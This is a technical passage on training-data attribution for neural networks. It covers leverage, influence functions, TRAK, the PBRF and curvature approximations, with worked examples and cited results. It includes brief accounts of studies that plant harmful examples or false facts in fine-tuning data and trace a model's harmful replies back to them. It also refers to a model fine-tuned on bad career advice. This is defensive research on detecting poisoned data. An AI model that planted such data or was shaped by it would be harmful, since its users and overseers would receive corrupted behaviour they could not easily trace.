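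A leverage above 1 makes $1-h_i$ negative, and a two-example model shows what goes wrong. The model has one parameter and predicts $\theta$ for example A and $e^\theta$ for example B. If their targets are −1.5 and 2.5, the best fit is $\theta=0$, with predictions of 0 and 1 and residuals of −1.5 and +1.5. Both output gradients are 1, so the Gauss–Newton matrix is 2 and each tangential leverage is 0.5. The second derivative of $e^\theta$ is also 1, which lowers the full Hessian to $2-1.5=0.5$ and raises each Jacobian leverage to 2. Raising B's target by 0.1 and refitting does raise its fitted value by almost 0.2. The estimates for deletion are:

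| Change in $\theta$ | Deleting A | Deleting B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | +0.92 | −1.50 |
| Influence function, full Hessian | +3.00 | −3.00 |
| The same, divided by $1-2$ | −3.00 | +3.00 |
| Newton step, full Hessian | −3.00 | −1.50 |
| Influence function, Gauss–Newton | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| The same, divided by $1-0.5$ | +1.50 | −1.50 |

With the full Hessian, the influence function gives estimates that are too large for both examples, which cannot happen in linear least squares. Dividing by $1-h_i$ then reverses the sign of both estimates.

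The Newton step is exact for B and has the wrong sign for A. Example A contributes curvature of 1 to a total of 0.5, so without it the remaining loss curves downwards at $\theta=0$ and the Newton step moves towards a maximum. Example B contributes −0.5, so deleting it increases the curvature. The factor $1-h_i$ cannot represent that increase, because it is based on a contribution of $g_ig_i^\top$ from every example. In a model with many parameters, an example's second-derivative term can also change the curvature in directions other than $g_i$, which a single leverage value cannot correct for.

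The Gauss–Newton version ignores that term, which avoids the problem. Each example then contributes $g_ig_i^\top$, so its leverage cannot exceed 1 and dividing by $1-h_i$ never reverses a sign. Here the corrected estimate is exact for B. For A it has the right sign but is about 60% too large.

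## Does high leverage still signal influence when the features are gradients?

When computed with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a network's leverages stay between 0 and 1, as in linear regression. But classical regressions have more examples than parameters, whereas fine-tuning usually has fewer. The bad-advice dataset has 5,900 examples, while the adapter for a single large weight matrix can have 262,000 trainable parameters. Every example can then have the same leverage, unless the analyst adds damping or reduces the gradients to fewer dimensions.

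### More parameters than examples

The leverages in a regression add up to the number of independent directions among the feature vectors. With plenty of examples, that number is $p$. If a model has more parameters than examples, and no gradient is a weighted sum of the others, there are only $n$ directions. The $n$ leverages then add up to $n$, and since none can exceed 1, each equals 1. $G^\top G$ has no inverse in this case, so leverage here means the limit as damping shrinks to zero. Such a model can fit any set of targets exactly.

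Deletions can still have very different effects. Let $K = GG^\top$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of the gradients' inner products. With damping $\lambda$, the hat matrix is $K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, and subtracting it from the identity leaves $\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. That matrix turns the targets $y$ into residuals, and its diagonal entries are $1-h_i$. Dividing one by the other gives the left-out residual:

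$$\frac{e_i}{1-h_i} = \frac{\lambda\,[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y]_i}{\lambda\,[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{ii}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}} \quad\text{as } \lambda\to 0 .$$

As with the two memorised examples described earlier, $\lambda$ cancels and the ratio stays finite. For the first of those examples, the formula gives 2 divided by 4/3, or 1.5, the same value as refitting. In a linearised network, $y$ is each target minus the starting model's prediction.

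$1/[K^{-1}]_{ii}$ is the squared length of the part of $g_i$ that no combination of the other gradients can reproduce. When damping is very weak, $1-h_i$ is approximately $\lambda[K^{-1}]_{ii}$. Leverages of 0.9990 and 0.9998 therefore still indicate how much of each gradient is unique to its example.

Shortening the gradients also keeps the leverages from all being equal. If TRAK's random projection reduces each gradient to $k$ numbers, with $k$ smaller than $n$, the average leverage becomes $k/n$. Park and colleagues used 20,000 dimensions for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, giving an average of 0.40, and 15,000 for the roughly 1.3 million images of ImageNet, giving about 0.01. Doubling $k$ would double these averages without changing the network or the data, so a leverage of 0.5 means little unless one also knows $k$.

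### Damping and the order of the examples

Damping is easiest to follow when the gradients are orthogonal. $K$ is then diagonal, and

$$h_i = \frac{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2+\lambda}.$$

Leverage now depends only on the length of the gradient and on $\lambda$. Take three examples with squared gradient lengths of 100, 10 and 1. Suppose training has to raise the model's output by 1 on each of them, and consider a query whose gradient has length 1 and makes the same angle with all three. Deleting an example changes the query by the following amounts, leaving out the sign:

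| Squared length | Leverage, λ = 0.01 | Effect | Leverage, λ = 10 | Effect | Leverage, λ = 1,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0052 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |

Changing $\lambda$ can change how the examples rank by effect, but not how they rank by leverage. Under strong damping, the example with the longest gradient has the largest effect, as the heuristic predicts. Under weak damping, it has the smallest. When the gradient is long, the output responds strongly to the parameters, so a small parameter change can fit the example with little effect on other predictions. Fitting an example with a short gradient requires a large parameter change. The effect is proportional to $\lVert g_i\rVert/(\lVert g_i\rVert^2+\lambda)$, which is greatest at a leverage of one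 half.

The true effects depend on the damping implicit in the training procedure, which may be quite different from the analyst's $\lambda$. Brief fine-tuning, which stops well before it fits every example, probably behaves more like strong damping, since each gradient has moved the parameters roughly in proportion to its length. A model trained until it has memorised its data is closer to the first pair of columns.

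When gradients overlap, even the ranking by leverage depends on $\lambda$. Under strong damping, $h_i$ is close to $\lVert g_i\rVert^2/\lambda$, so the longest gradients rank highest. Under weak damping, the ranking depends on the part of each gradient that the others don't share, so a long gradient that is nearly a combination of others can fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

Attribution scores are sensitive to the same choices. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the damping and the projection dimension of several methods on two image classifiers and the language model GPT-2, and compared the scores with 50 retrained models in each experiment. In one case, raising the damping a hundredfold tripled the linear datamodeling score. The best settings differed between datasets and models.

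TRAK's accuracy falls when the projection dimension $k$ grows too large. With 8,192 dimensions and little damping, TRAK did poorly, but with well-chosen damping it scored better than it did at lower dimensions. Leverage can help explain why. As $k$ approaches the number of training examples $n$, the average leverage approaches 1, and the inverse matrix gives very large weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. Wang and colleagues derive a procedure for choosing the damping without retraining. The procedure is designed to make influence estimates accurate, so the value it selects may not make leverage a useful ranking.

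### What makes a gradient long

If leverage largely follows gradient length, then in language models it depends strongly on the length of the reply. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and found that shorter replies had longer gradients, with a few very long ones among the shortest replies. This happens because the loss on a reply is averaged over its tokens, so its gradient is the average of the token gradients, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. If the token gradients were orthogonal and equally long, a reply of 400 tokens would have a gradient one tenth as long as a reply of 4 tokens and, under strong damping, one hundredth of the leverage.

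Summing over tokens would reverse this bias, because the sum of many orthogonal vectors is longer than any one of them. TRAK sums this way for language models. So whether short or long replies have higher leverage can depend on how the code combines tokens, regardless of what the replies contain.

Loss is another factor, at least for loss gradients, which contain the residual and so tend to be long for examples that the model predicts badly. TracIn adds up dot products of loss gradients at several points during training and uses no inverse matrix. An example's self-influence is its squared gradient length times the learning rate, summed over those points, and mislabelled examples tend to have high values.

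Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, count the same quantity against an example. They define a training step's contribution as the amount by which it brings the parameters closer to their final values. If $\Delta$ is the step and $r$ is the remaining distance and direction to the final parameters, the squared distance falls by

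$$2\,\Delta^\top r - \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

A long step can take the model much closer to where it ends up or much further from it, so length alone does not establish that an example helped to make the model what it is.

Answer format affects the direction of a gradient, and leverage depends partly on how many other examples share that direction. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON (a structured data format). They compared gradients across the 35 resulting datasets in eight language models. Datasets with similar formats but different tasks had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after correcting for noise in the individual gradients. Datasets with the same questions but a different class of format had a similarity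 of about zero.

The study used loss gradients of supervised examples and did not measure leverage or gradient length. Still, it suggests that an answer could have high leverage just because its format is unusual. In the career advice data, a bulleted answer among answers written in paragraphs might have higher leverage than one that gives especially dangerous advice.

### Finding mislabelled images

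An experiment by Li, Li and Chen (2025) seems to strongly support leverage. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, they flipped 5,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by $\phi^\top Q^{-1}\phi$, where $\phi$ is an image's gradient and $Q$ is the damped average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the training set. They call this score self-influence and describe it as mathematically equivalent to leverage. It does have the form of a leverage multiplied by 50,000, with a damping of 5 when the average in $Q$ is rewritten as a sum.

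The ranking worked very well, with an AUROC of 0.970. This means that a randomly chosen flipped image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 97% of the time. The top fifth of the list contained 94.1% of the flipped images, or about 4,700 wrong labels among 10,000 images.

Ordinary leverage depends only on the features, not on the labels. The experiment trained only the last layer of the network, which has 5,130 parameters. The frozen layers turn each image into 512 numbers that are the same whatever the image's label. Leverage computed from these numbers could not separate randomly flipped labels from clean ones, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

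The paper's main text describes $\phi$ as the gradient of the network's output, but the appendix on implementation defines it as the gradient of the loss. The results fit the appendix's definition. For a linear last layer with input $x$, the squared length of the loss gradient is $\lVert y-p\rVert^2\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0s elsewhere, and $p$ lists the predicted probabilities. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to an image's true class and 0.1 to one other class. With the correct label, $\lVert y-p\rVert^2$ is 0.02. Changing the label to a third class raises it to 1.82, which is 91 times as large.

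TRAK's output is the log-odds of the labelled class, so it also depends on the label. But apart from the sign, its gradient is the loss gradient divided by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. This division removes most of the difference, and the corresponding values are 2.00 and 1.82. The length of an output gradient would therefore be of little use for detecting a flipped label, although its direction might still look unusual.

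The score that found the flipped labels combined leverage with the residual, and the residual probably contributed most to finding them. Li, Li and Chen did not compare the score with a simple ranking by training loss, so the experiment cannot show how much leverage added. They argue that mislabelled images lie in sparse regions of feature space and so have high leverage. That can be true when the features are loss gradients, because a wrong label changes an example's gradient, but it is not true of the frozen image features, which do not depend on the label.

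Finding bad labels is also a different task from finding influential examples. In a smaller test with 5,000 images, removing those with the highest attribution scores did not consistently lower the model's accuracy, and sometimes seemed to stabilise it.

### A score without a query

Leverage does not depend on the query, so it ranks the training examples the same way for every behaviour. For the model trained on bad career advice, the same examples would top the list whether the investigator asked about scuba diving, ruling the world or laying out a CV. At best, the list could show which examples affect the model in general.

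Influence estimates depend on the query, but a few examples with large residuals and high leverage can still dominate them. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) computed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The lists had 50,000 entries in total but only 4,869 different images. On average, the model gave these images a probability of just 0.511 for their own labels, so many of them were probably atypical or mislabelled.

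Their remedy is to look for the training example that could change the loss on the test image most when reweighted. The reweighting may shift the model's losses in general by only a small fixed amount. Under this limit, the chosen example is the one with the largest relative influence, which is its influence on the test image's loss divided by the square root of its self-influence. With this ranking, the lists contained 26,430 different images, and the average probability rose to 0.928.

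In least squares, this division removes leverage and the size of the residual together. For a prediction at $x_*$, it gives

$$\frac{-x_*^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{\sqrt{h_i\,e_i^2}} = -\operatorname{sign}(e_i)\,\sqrt{h_*}\;\rho_{*i} .$$

This leaves Cook's correlation $\rho_{*i}$, the alignment between the example and the query, along with a sign and a constant. The result is specific to the query but no longer estimates the effect of deleting the example. In the five-point regression, deleting the point at 10 changes the prediction at position 4 by far the most. But that point's correlation with the prediction is 0.47, the lowest of the five, so relative influence ranks it last.

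Barshan and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a digit classifier. For each of 100 test images, they removed the training image that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing the images ranked highest by ordinary influence functions changed the parameters by 0.039 on average, about ten times as much as removing those ranked highest by relative influence. They wanted to explain predictions to users, but they note that the recurring high-loss examples may be what someone debugging a model wants to see. An investigator tracing harmful behaviour is often doing that kind of debugging.

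Language model researchers also normalise gradients, partly because of the effects of reply length. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their magnitudes. Format still has an effect because it influences gradient direction. Kim and colleagues found that when the target was a multiple-choice benchmark, LESS selected examples with single-letter answers 3.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict.

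Whether normalising helps depends on what the investigator is looking for. Li, Zhao and colleagues hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones, fine-tuned three models on the mixture, and used TracIn to trace harmful replies back to the hidden examples. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.05 for a random one. Raw gradients scored from 0.12 to 0.26. Layer normalisation, which evens out the scale of the gradients, raised the scores to 0.33 to 0.59.

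When they planted 100 factual errors about silver among 900 clean examples instead, normalisation lowered the scores from 0.55–0.70 to 0.34–0.47. A second set of errors, about Canada, showed a smaller drop. Reply length may explain the difference. The published examples of planted errors are single sentences, and short replies have large gradients, so the raw scores would have favoured the planted errors partly because they were short.

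### Does dividing by one minus leverage help?

Leverage also enters the exact leave-one-out formula as a correction, and two groups disagree about whether that correction matters. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that dividing influence estimates by $1-h_i$ made them far more accurate. Park and colleagues tried the same division in TRAK, saw no change in a linear datamodeling score of 0.499, and left it out. Both groups used the cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10, so their experiments are easy to compare:

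| | TRAK | Rescaled influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Features | randomly projected gradients of a trained network | fixed outputs of a pretrained network |
| Dimensions | 2,000 | 2,048 |
| Training examples | 10,000 | 9,600 |
| Dimensions per example | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Regularisation in the formula | none beyond the projection | weak ridge penalty |
| Examples removed | a random half | 0.1% to 5%, often similar or influential ones |
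| Measure | rank correlation | size of the change |

Lower leverages in TRAK don't explain the disagreement, because the number of dimensions per example is practically the same in both cases. Regularisation doesn't explain it either, because it was weak in both.

When leverages are similar, leaving out the leverage correction shrinks the influence estimates but preserves their order, so a rank correlation does not reveal the error. Random projection probably makes the leverages in TRAK more similar. If the full gradients were orthogonal and equally long, projecting 10,000 of them to 2,000 dimensions would give nearly all of them leverages between 0.18 and 0.22. Real gradients are less regular, so their leverages will vary more.

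The choice of removed examples matters too. In TRAK's test, bad estimates for a few examples have little effect among thousands of others. The small groups that Rubinstein and Hopkins removed may have leverages far from the average, and the uncorrected estimates sometimes put groups in the wrong order on these same photographs. Tracing a harmful behaviour to a single example is more like removing these small groups than like TRAK's test.

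The correction did help one version of TRAK, which kept the $p_i(1-p_i)$ weights of logistic regression in the matrix. Dividing by $1-h_i$ raised its score from 0.403 to 0.430. These weights vary a lot between confident and uncertain examples, which may have made the leverages more uneven and so given the correction more effect. This version still scored lower than the one without weights. Park and colleagues tested the correction only on this dataset, and they suggest it may be useful outside classification.

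TRAK also takes the residual from the network but the leverage from a regression on projected gradients. In the logistic regressions of Rubinstein and Hopkins, both come from the same fitted model with the same penalty. The mismatch in TRAK can cause trouble because, as the derivation with $K$ shows, $\lambda$ cancels only if the residual and $1-h_i$ shrink together. In the example with a squared gradient length of 100, $1-h_i$ is about 0.0001 if the analyst chooses $\lambda = 0.01$. If the network's residual on that example is 0.08, the corrected value is about 800, which is absurd when the targets are 0 and 1.

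For a fine-tuned language model with more parameters than examples, dividing by $1-h_i$ is safe only if the damping matches how closely training fitted the data. With too little damping, applying the correction can be worse than omitting it.

### The verdict on the heuristic

High leverage does not imply a large effect when the features are gradients, and this is even clearer than in linear regression. If the gradients are linearly independent and there is no damping, every example has the highest possible leverage, including those whose deletion would change nothing of interest.

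The necessity version fails as well, but something close to it is true. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of any influence estimate. If $M$ is the damped curvature matrix,

$$\big|\nabla\phi^\top M^{-1}\nabla\ell_i\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\nabla\phi^\top M^{-1}\nabla\phi}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\nabla\ell_i^\top M^{-1}\nabla\ell_i} .$$

The first factor depends only on the query, and the second is the square root of the example's self-influence. An example with very low self-influence therefore has a small influence estimate for every query, so an investigator who trusts the estimates could set it aside before choosing a query.

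Leverage gives no such assurance because it leaves out the residual. In logistic regression, an example whose label has probability $p$ under the model has a self-influence of $h(1-p)/p$, where $h$ is its leverage. At a leverage of 0.01, self-influence is 0.99 if the model gives the label a probability of 0.01, and about 0.0001 if the probability is 0.99. Two examples with the same leverage can therefore differ in self-influence by a factor of nearly 10,000. Even self-influence limits only the estimated effect of deleting an example, and the true effect can be large if the model has memorised it.

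The remaining question is whether leverage can still rank examples by influence. In linear regression with equal noise, leverage was modestly related to the average effect of deleting an example. With gradient features, the relationship depends on how far training went. It can hold when training was brief and the examples needed similar corrections, but it can reverse when the model has fitted every example. Leverage also partly reflects reply length and possibly format, and the analyst's choice of damping can change the ranking. None of these experiments ranked a network's training examples by label-blind leverage and then compared the ranking with retraining. Their successes came from scores that also included the residual, the query or both.

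## How closely the estimates match retraining

The leave-one-out identity is exact for the linear regression used to approximate a network, but retraining the network may give a quite different result. Researchers have tested this on small image classifiers and, more recently, on language models, and the results depend heavily on what they count as retraining.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, deleted single training examples, retrained the model, and compared the measured changes in test loss with the influence estimates. The correlation was 0.999 for a logistic regression but 0.03 for a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of stacked layers. To find out why, they altered the retraining procedure step by step until it matched what an influence function calculates, and measured how much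 each step mattered.

Retraining usually starts from the original random parameters, whereas an influence function describes movement away from the trained ones. If the loss has a single minimum, the starting point makes no difference. But a network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where it started. Bae and colleagues call the resulting difference the warm-start gap. For the two memorised examples described earlier, retraining from scratch without the first example changed its prediction by −1.5. If training instead continues from the old parameters, the change is 0, because the second example already has zero loss and the parameters don't move.

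The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts like a penalty on distance from the trained parameters, so a damped estimate describes retraining that stays close to them. The non-convergence gap arises because training normally stops before the gradient reaches zero. If training then continues without one example, some of the change in the model comes from the extra training rather than from removing the example.

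The other two parts are errors in the calculation itself. Linearisation error comes from the straight-line approximations, and solver error comes from computing the inverse-matrix product only roughly.

In every network that Bae and colleagues tried, the three gaps contributed more than the two errors to the mismatch between the estimates and retraining. The networks included an autoencoder, several convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer trained on news text. For the transformer, the non-convergence gap was the largest. The warm-start gap may also help explain Koh and Liang's good result for their convolutional network, which they did not retrain from scratch.

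No setting removes all five parts at once. More damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. Longer training narrows the non-convergence gap, but Wang and colleagues found that scores from a later checkpoint sometimes predicted retraining less well. They leave the reason as an open question.

### The quantity that influence functions do estimate

Building all three gaps into the training objective gives what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With losses summed over examples, it is the solution of

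$$\min_\theta\;\sum_j D_j(\theta) \;-\; \ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2 .$$

$D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's new output on example $j$ is from its current output. For squared error, it is half the squared change in the output. The PBRF is the model that results from making the trained model worse on example $i$ while keeping its predictions and parameters close to what they were.

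Influence estimates match this quantity much better than they match retraining. On handwritten digits, the rank correlations between influence estimates and three versions of the "true" effect on test loss were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
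| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, so a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily arise by chance. The difference between the first and last columns is too large to arise that way.

The PBRF also shows where leverage belongs among the five parts. In linear least squares without damping, write $\delta$ for the change in the parameters. The objective then becomes, apart from a constant,

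$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\big(X^\top X - x_ix_i^\top\big)\delta + e_i\,x_i^\top\delta ,$$

and its minimum is the exact leave-one-out identity, including the division by $1-h_i$. The influence function replaces $\ell_i$ with a straight line, which drops the term $x_ix_i^\top$ and with it the division. The missing leverage factor is therefore part of the linearisation error. In the logistic regressions of Rubinstein and Hopkins, the three gaps hardly existed and this factor was most of what remained. In a network where the gaps dominate, correcting for leverage may improve the estimate of the PBRF without bringing it noticeably closer to retraining.

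### Is the substitute good enough?

Bae and colleagues argue, in reply to critics of influence functions, that most uses do not require leave-one-out effects, and that someone looking for influential or mislabelled examples can use the PBRF instead. A forum post, *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, describes their test. They changed 10% of the labels in a set of digit images and ranked the images by self-influence. The top tenth contained about 60% of the wrong labels, about six times as many as a random tenth would. But the residual may account for most of this, as with the flipped CIFAR-10 labels, so the test gives little information about deletion.

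The post calls for a more demanding test, which is to predict the effect of removing examples and then retrain without them. When the post appeared, its author saw no strong evidence that influence functions could reliably make such predictions. A commenter also objected to using the PBRF in place of retraining, because a model that learns an example and then learns to do badly on it is not the same as one that was never trained on it. Memorised examples support this objection, since the PBRF leaves the model unchanged when the squared error on the example is zero.

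*LoRIF* has since tested the estimates directly on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The study chose 50 of 1,024 training texts at random and retrained the model without each one in turn. It repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs, and averaged both the measured effects and the influence estimates over the seeds. The rank correlation between the two, averaged over 487 queries, was 0.40.

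Another test removed groups of examples from a larger training set of 232,585 blocks of text. It measured the model's perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts a text. Removing the 1% of examples with the highest scores for a query raised perplexity on that query by 2.87 on average. Removing the 1% with the lowest scores lowered it by 0.68. Both removals shorten training by the same amount, so the difference must come from which examples were removed.

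These results support a moderate version of the reply. Whatever influence functions estimate is related to what happens on retraining, and the signs are right for large groups. But a correlation of 0.40 is too low to trust any single example's position in the list.

### Which part of TRAK causes the error

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) work out how much error TRAK's linearisation, random projection and leave-one-out formula each introduce when the numbers of examples and parameters are both large. Their version of the leave-one-out formula restores the division by $1-h_i$.

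Linearising the network causes an error of the same order as the effect being estimated. In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, the linearised effects of training examples on their own predictions were typically between 1.6 and 1.8 times the true size. The leave-one-out formula adds little further error. Its relative error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and in the simulation its results were nearly indistinguishable from those of refitting the linearised model.

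This result is compatible with Bae and colleagues' finding that linearisation error is small, because the two comparisons differ. Bae and colleagues compare with the PBRF, which includes damping that keeps the parameters near their old values, where a linear approximation works best. Tong and colleagues compare with an ordinary refit, which does not keep the parameters near their old values.

TRAK can still distinguish strong influence from weak influence. Let $\beta$ be the vector of true parameters, whose length Tong and colleagues expect to be much greater than 1 in large models. An example's effect on its own prediction is of order $\lVert\beta\rVert^2/n$, while its effect on an unrelated query is only of order $\lVert\beta\rVert/n$. Linearisation distorts both effects but preserves the gap between them, so a strongly influential example still stands out even though its estimated effect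 is wrong and the exact ranking may change.

Projection can close the gap between an example's effect on its own prediction and its effect on unrelated queries. If it keeps $k$ of $d$ dimensions, effects on an example's own prediction shrink by a factor of about $k/d$, but effects on unrelated queries shrink only by $\sqrt{k/d}$. This is because an example's effect on itself is proportional to its leverage, and the leverages add up to $k$ after projection instead of $d$. For a new query, the squared alignments with all training examples add up to the query's own leverage. When that total shrinks by a factor of $k/d$, each alignment shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt{k/d}$.

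In the simulation, Tong and colleagues compared the weakest effects of examples on themselves (the 5th percentile) with the strongest effects on unrelated queries (the 95th percentile):

| Stage | Ratio of weakest related to strongest unrelated effect |
|---|---|
| True effects | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| Projected to 75% of the dimensions | 1.42 |
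| Projected to 50% | 1.11 |
| Projected to 25% | 0.89 |
| Projected to 10% | 0.42 |

Below 1, the two groups overlap. Experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs showed a similar pattern.

The proofs assume fewer parameters than examples and a well-behaved curvature matrix. A fine-tuned language model has far more parameters than examples, and Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of that case. The separation is also clearest when the query is the training example itself. For a query that only resembles the example, the effect is smaller, in proportion to the correlation between them. A question about scuba diving has little in common with any one piece of career advice, so the most influential examples may stand out much less clearly.

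### When the linear picture is provably right

Linearisation is provably accurate for extremely wide networks. As layers get wider, each parameter moves less to fit the data, and the output gradients hardly change during training. The network then behaves like a regression on its initial gradients throughout training. Bae and colleagues also found in experiments that linearisation error fell as they widened the network.

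Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, prove that if a network is wide enough, deleting an example from the kernel regression (a regression that uses only the gradients' inner products) changes the test loss by nearly the same amount as retraining the network without that example. The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, in which only the first layer trains, with squared-error loss and a penalty on distance from the initial parameters. They tested widths from 10,000 to 80,000 on 5,000 images in two classes. As width increased, the correlation between the estimates and actual retraining rose from 0.977 to 0.996 for digits and from 0.968 to 0.996 for photographs.

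The theorem requires a far greater width. The required width contains a factor of $n^8$. A strong penalty partly offsets this, but even with the strongest penalty allowed, the width must grow at least as fast as $n^6$. For 5,000 images that is about $10^{22}$ units, ignoring constants. The experiments worked at a tiny fraction of that width, so the theorem clearly overestimates the width needed. Still, it does not cover language models, which have many layers, typically thousands of units wide, all trained at once with a different loss.

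The kernel regression contains the leverage correction, and Zhang and Zhang also ask what happens without it. They show that the relative error of an ordinary influence function is at least about

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $K$ of gradient inner products and $\lambda$ is the penalty. This is also the lowest leverage any example can have in that regression. With a weak penalty it approaches 1, and the estimates lose nearly all of their size. In their experiments the errors were also related to how densely the training data surrounded an example. Their theory predicts smaller errors in dense regions, as one would expect if leverage is the cause, since examples with many neighbours have less of it.

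### Approximating the curvature of a large model

The Gauss–Newton matrix for a single full weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) summarises K-FAC, the usual way around this problem.

K-FAC ignores the curvature between layers. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the outer product of the activations $a$ that enter the layer and the gradient $\delta$ at its output. K-FAC averages $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ separately, then combines the two averages as if activations and output gradients varied independently. For the 4,096-wide matrix, it stores and decomposes two matrices of 16.8 million entries each.

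EK-FAC improves on K-FAC by correcting its eigenvalues. It keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the mean squared gradient along each one directly. This gives the right curvature in each direction, although the directions themselves may still be slightly wrong.

TRAK uses random projection to shorten the gradients before computing any curvature. A newer variant, LoGRA, multiplies each layer's gradient by a thin random matrix on each side to make it smaller. *LoRIF* compresses the result again. In one of its settings for GPT-2, a projected gradient has 192 by 768 entries, or 147,456 numbers. LoRIF stores it as the product of one column and one row, which takes 960 numbers. It approximates the curvature in a similar way, by keeping the directions along which the training gradients vary most.

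Here is what these shortcuts cost in accuracy on GPT-2, where the times are for a batch of 487 queries and leave out preparation:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| *LoRIF*, largest setting | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| *LoRIF*, small setting | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds |
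| Gradient dot products, no curvature | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of representations | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

EK-FAC is slow because it recomputes every training gradient for each batch of queries. Compressing the gradients loses some accuracy, but leaving out the curvature loses most of it, as in TRAK's test on cats and dogs. LoRIF and LoGRA ranked in the same order on the 50 single deletions, where LoGRA's correlation was 0.36.

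Heo and colleagues compress gradients further by choosing the directions that best preserve influence scores for unknown future queries, then storing only the gradient's sign along each direction and one scale per layer. On GPT-2, 96 kilobytes per example gave a higher datamodeling score than rival compression methods achieved with 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, the score was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, which needs 162 megabytes per example.

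Heo and colleagues then applied the method to OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. For the largest, storing one training gradient took 0.25 seconds on a single processor after some preparation, so 5,900 examples would take about 24 minutes. Retraining was infeasible at this size, so they measured agreement with EK-FAC instead. Across settings on GPT-2, closer agreement with EK-FAC on the top-ranked examples was correlated with better prediction of retraining, with a coefficient of 0.95. But a method that matched EK-FAC exactly would also have its errors, and no one has measured how large those are for a model with 32 billion parameters.

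### Differentiating through the training run

Better curvature estimates cannot remove the gaps that come from assuming an optimum. Unrolling avoids the assumption by following the effect of an example through the training steps that actually took place. Suppose that training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Dropping example $i$ from the batch at step $t$ shifts the next parameters by $\eta\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$. To first order, each later step multiplies this shift by $I-\eta H_s$, where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Adding up the shifts from every step that used the example gives

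$$\Delta_i \approx \nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top\!\!\sum_{t:\,i\in B_t}\!(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{t+1})\,\eta\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

This formula has no inverse and does not require a minimum. The influence function is a special case. If every batch contains all the data, and the gradient and Hessian stay constant, the sum becomes

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^k = H^{-1}\big(I-(I-\eta H)^T\big),$$

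which approaches $H^{-1}$ as training goes on, provided the learning rate is small enough and the loss curves upwards in every direction. In nearly flat directions it is only about $\eta T$ after $T$ steps, so stopping early acts like damping of roughly $1/(\eta T)$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions as a limit of unrolling under more general conditions, without requiring a convex loss.

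SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature within each as roughly constant, so it needs a handful of saved checkpoints rather than every step. It still takes so much computation that at least one academic team had to leave it out of a comparison in 2026.

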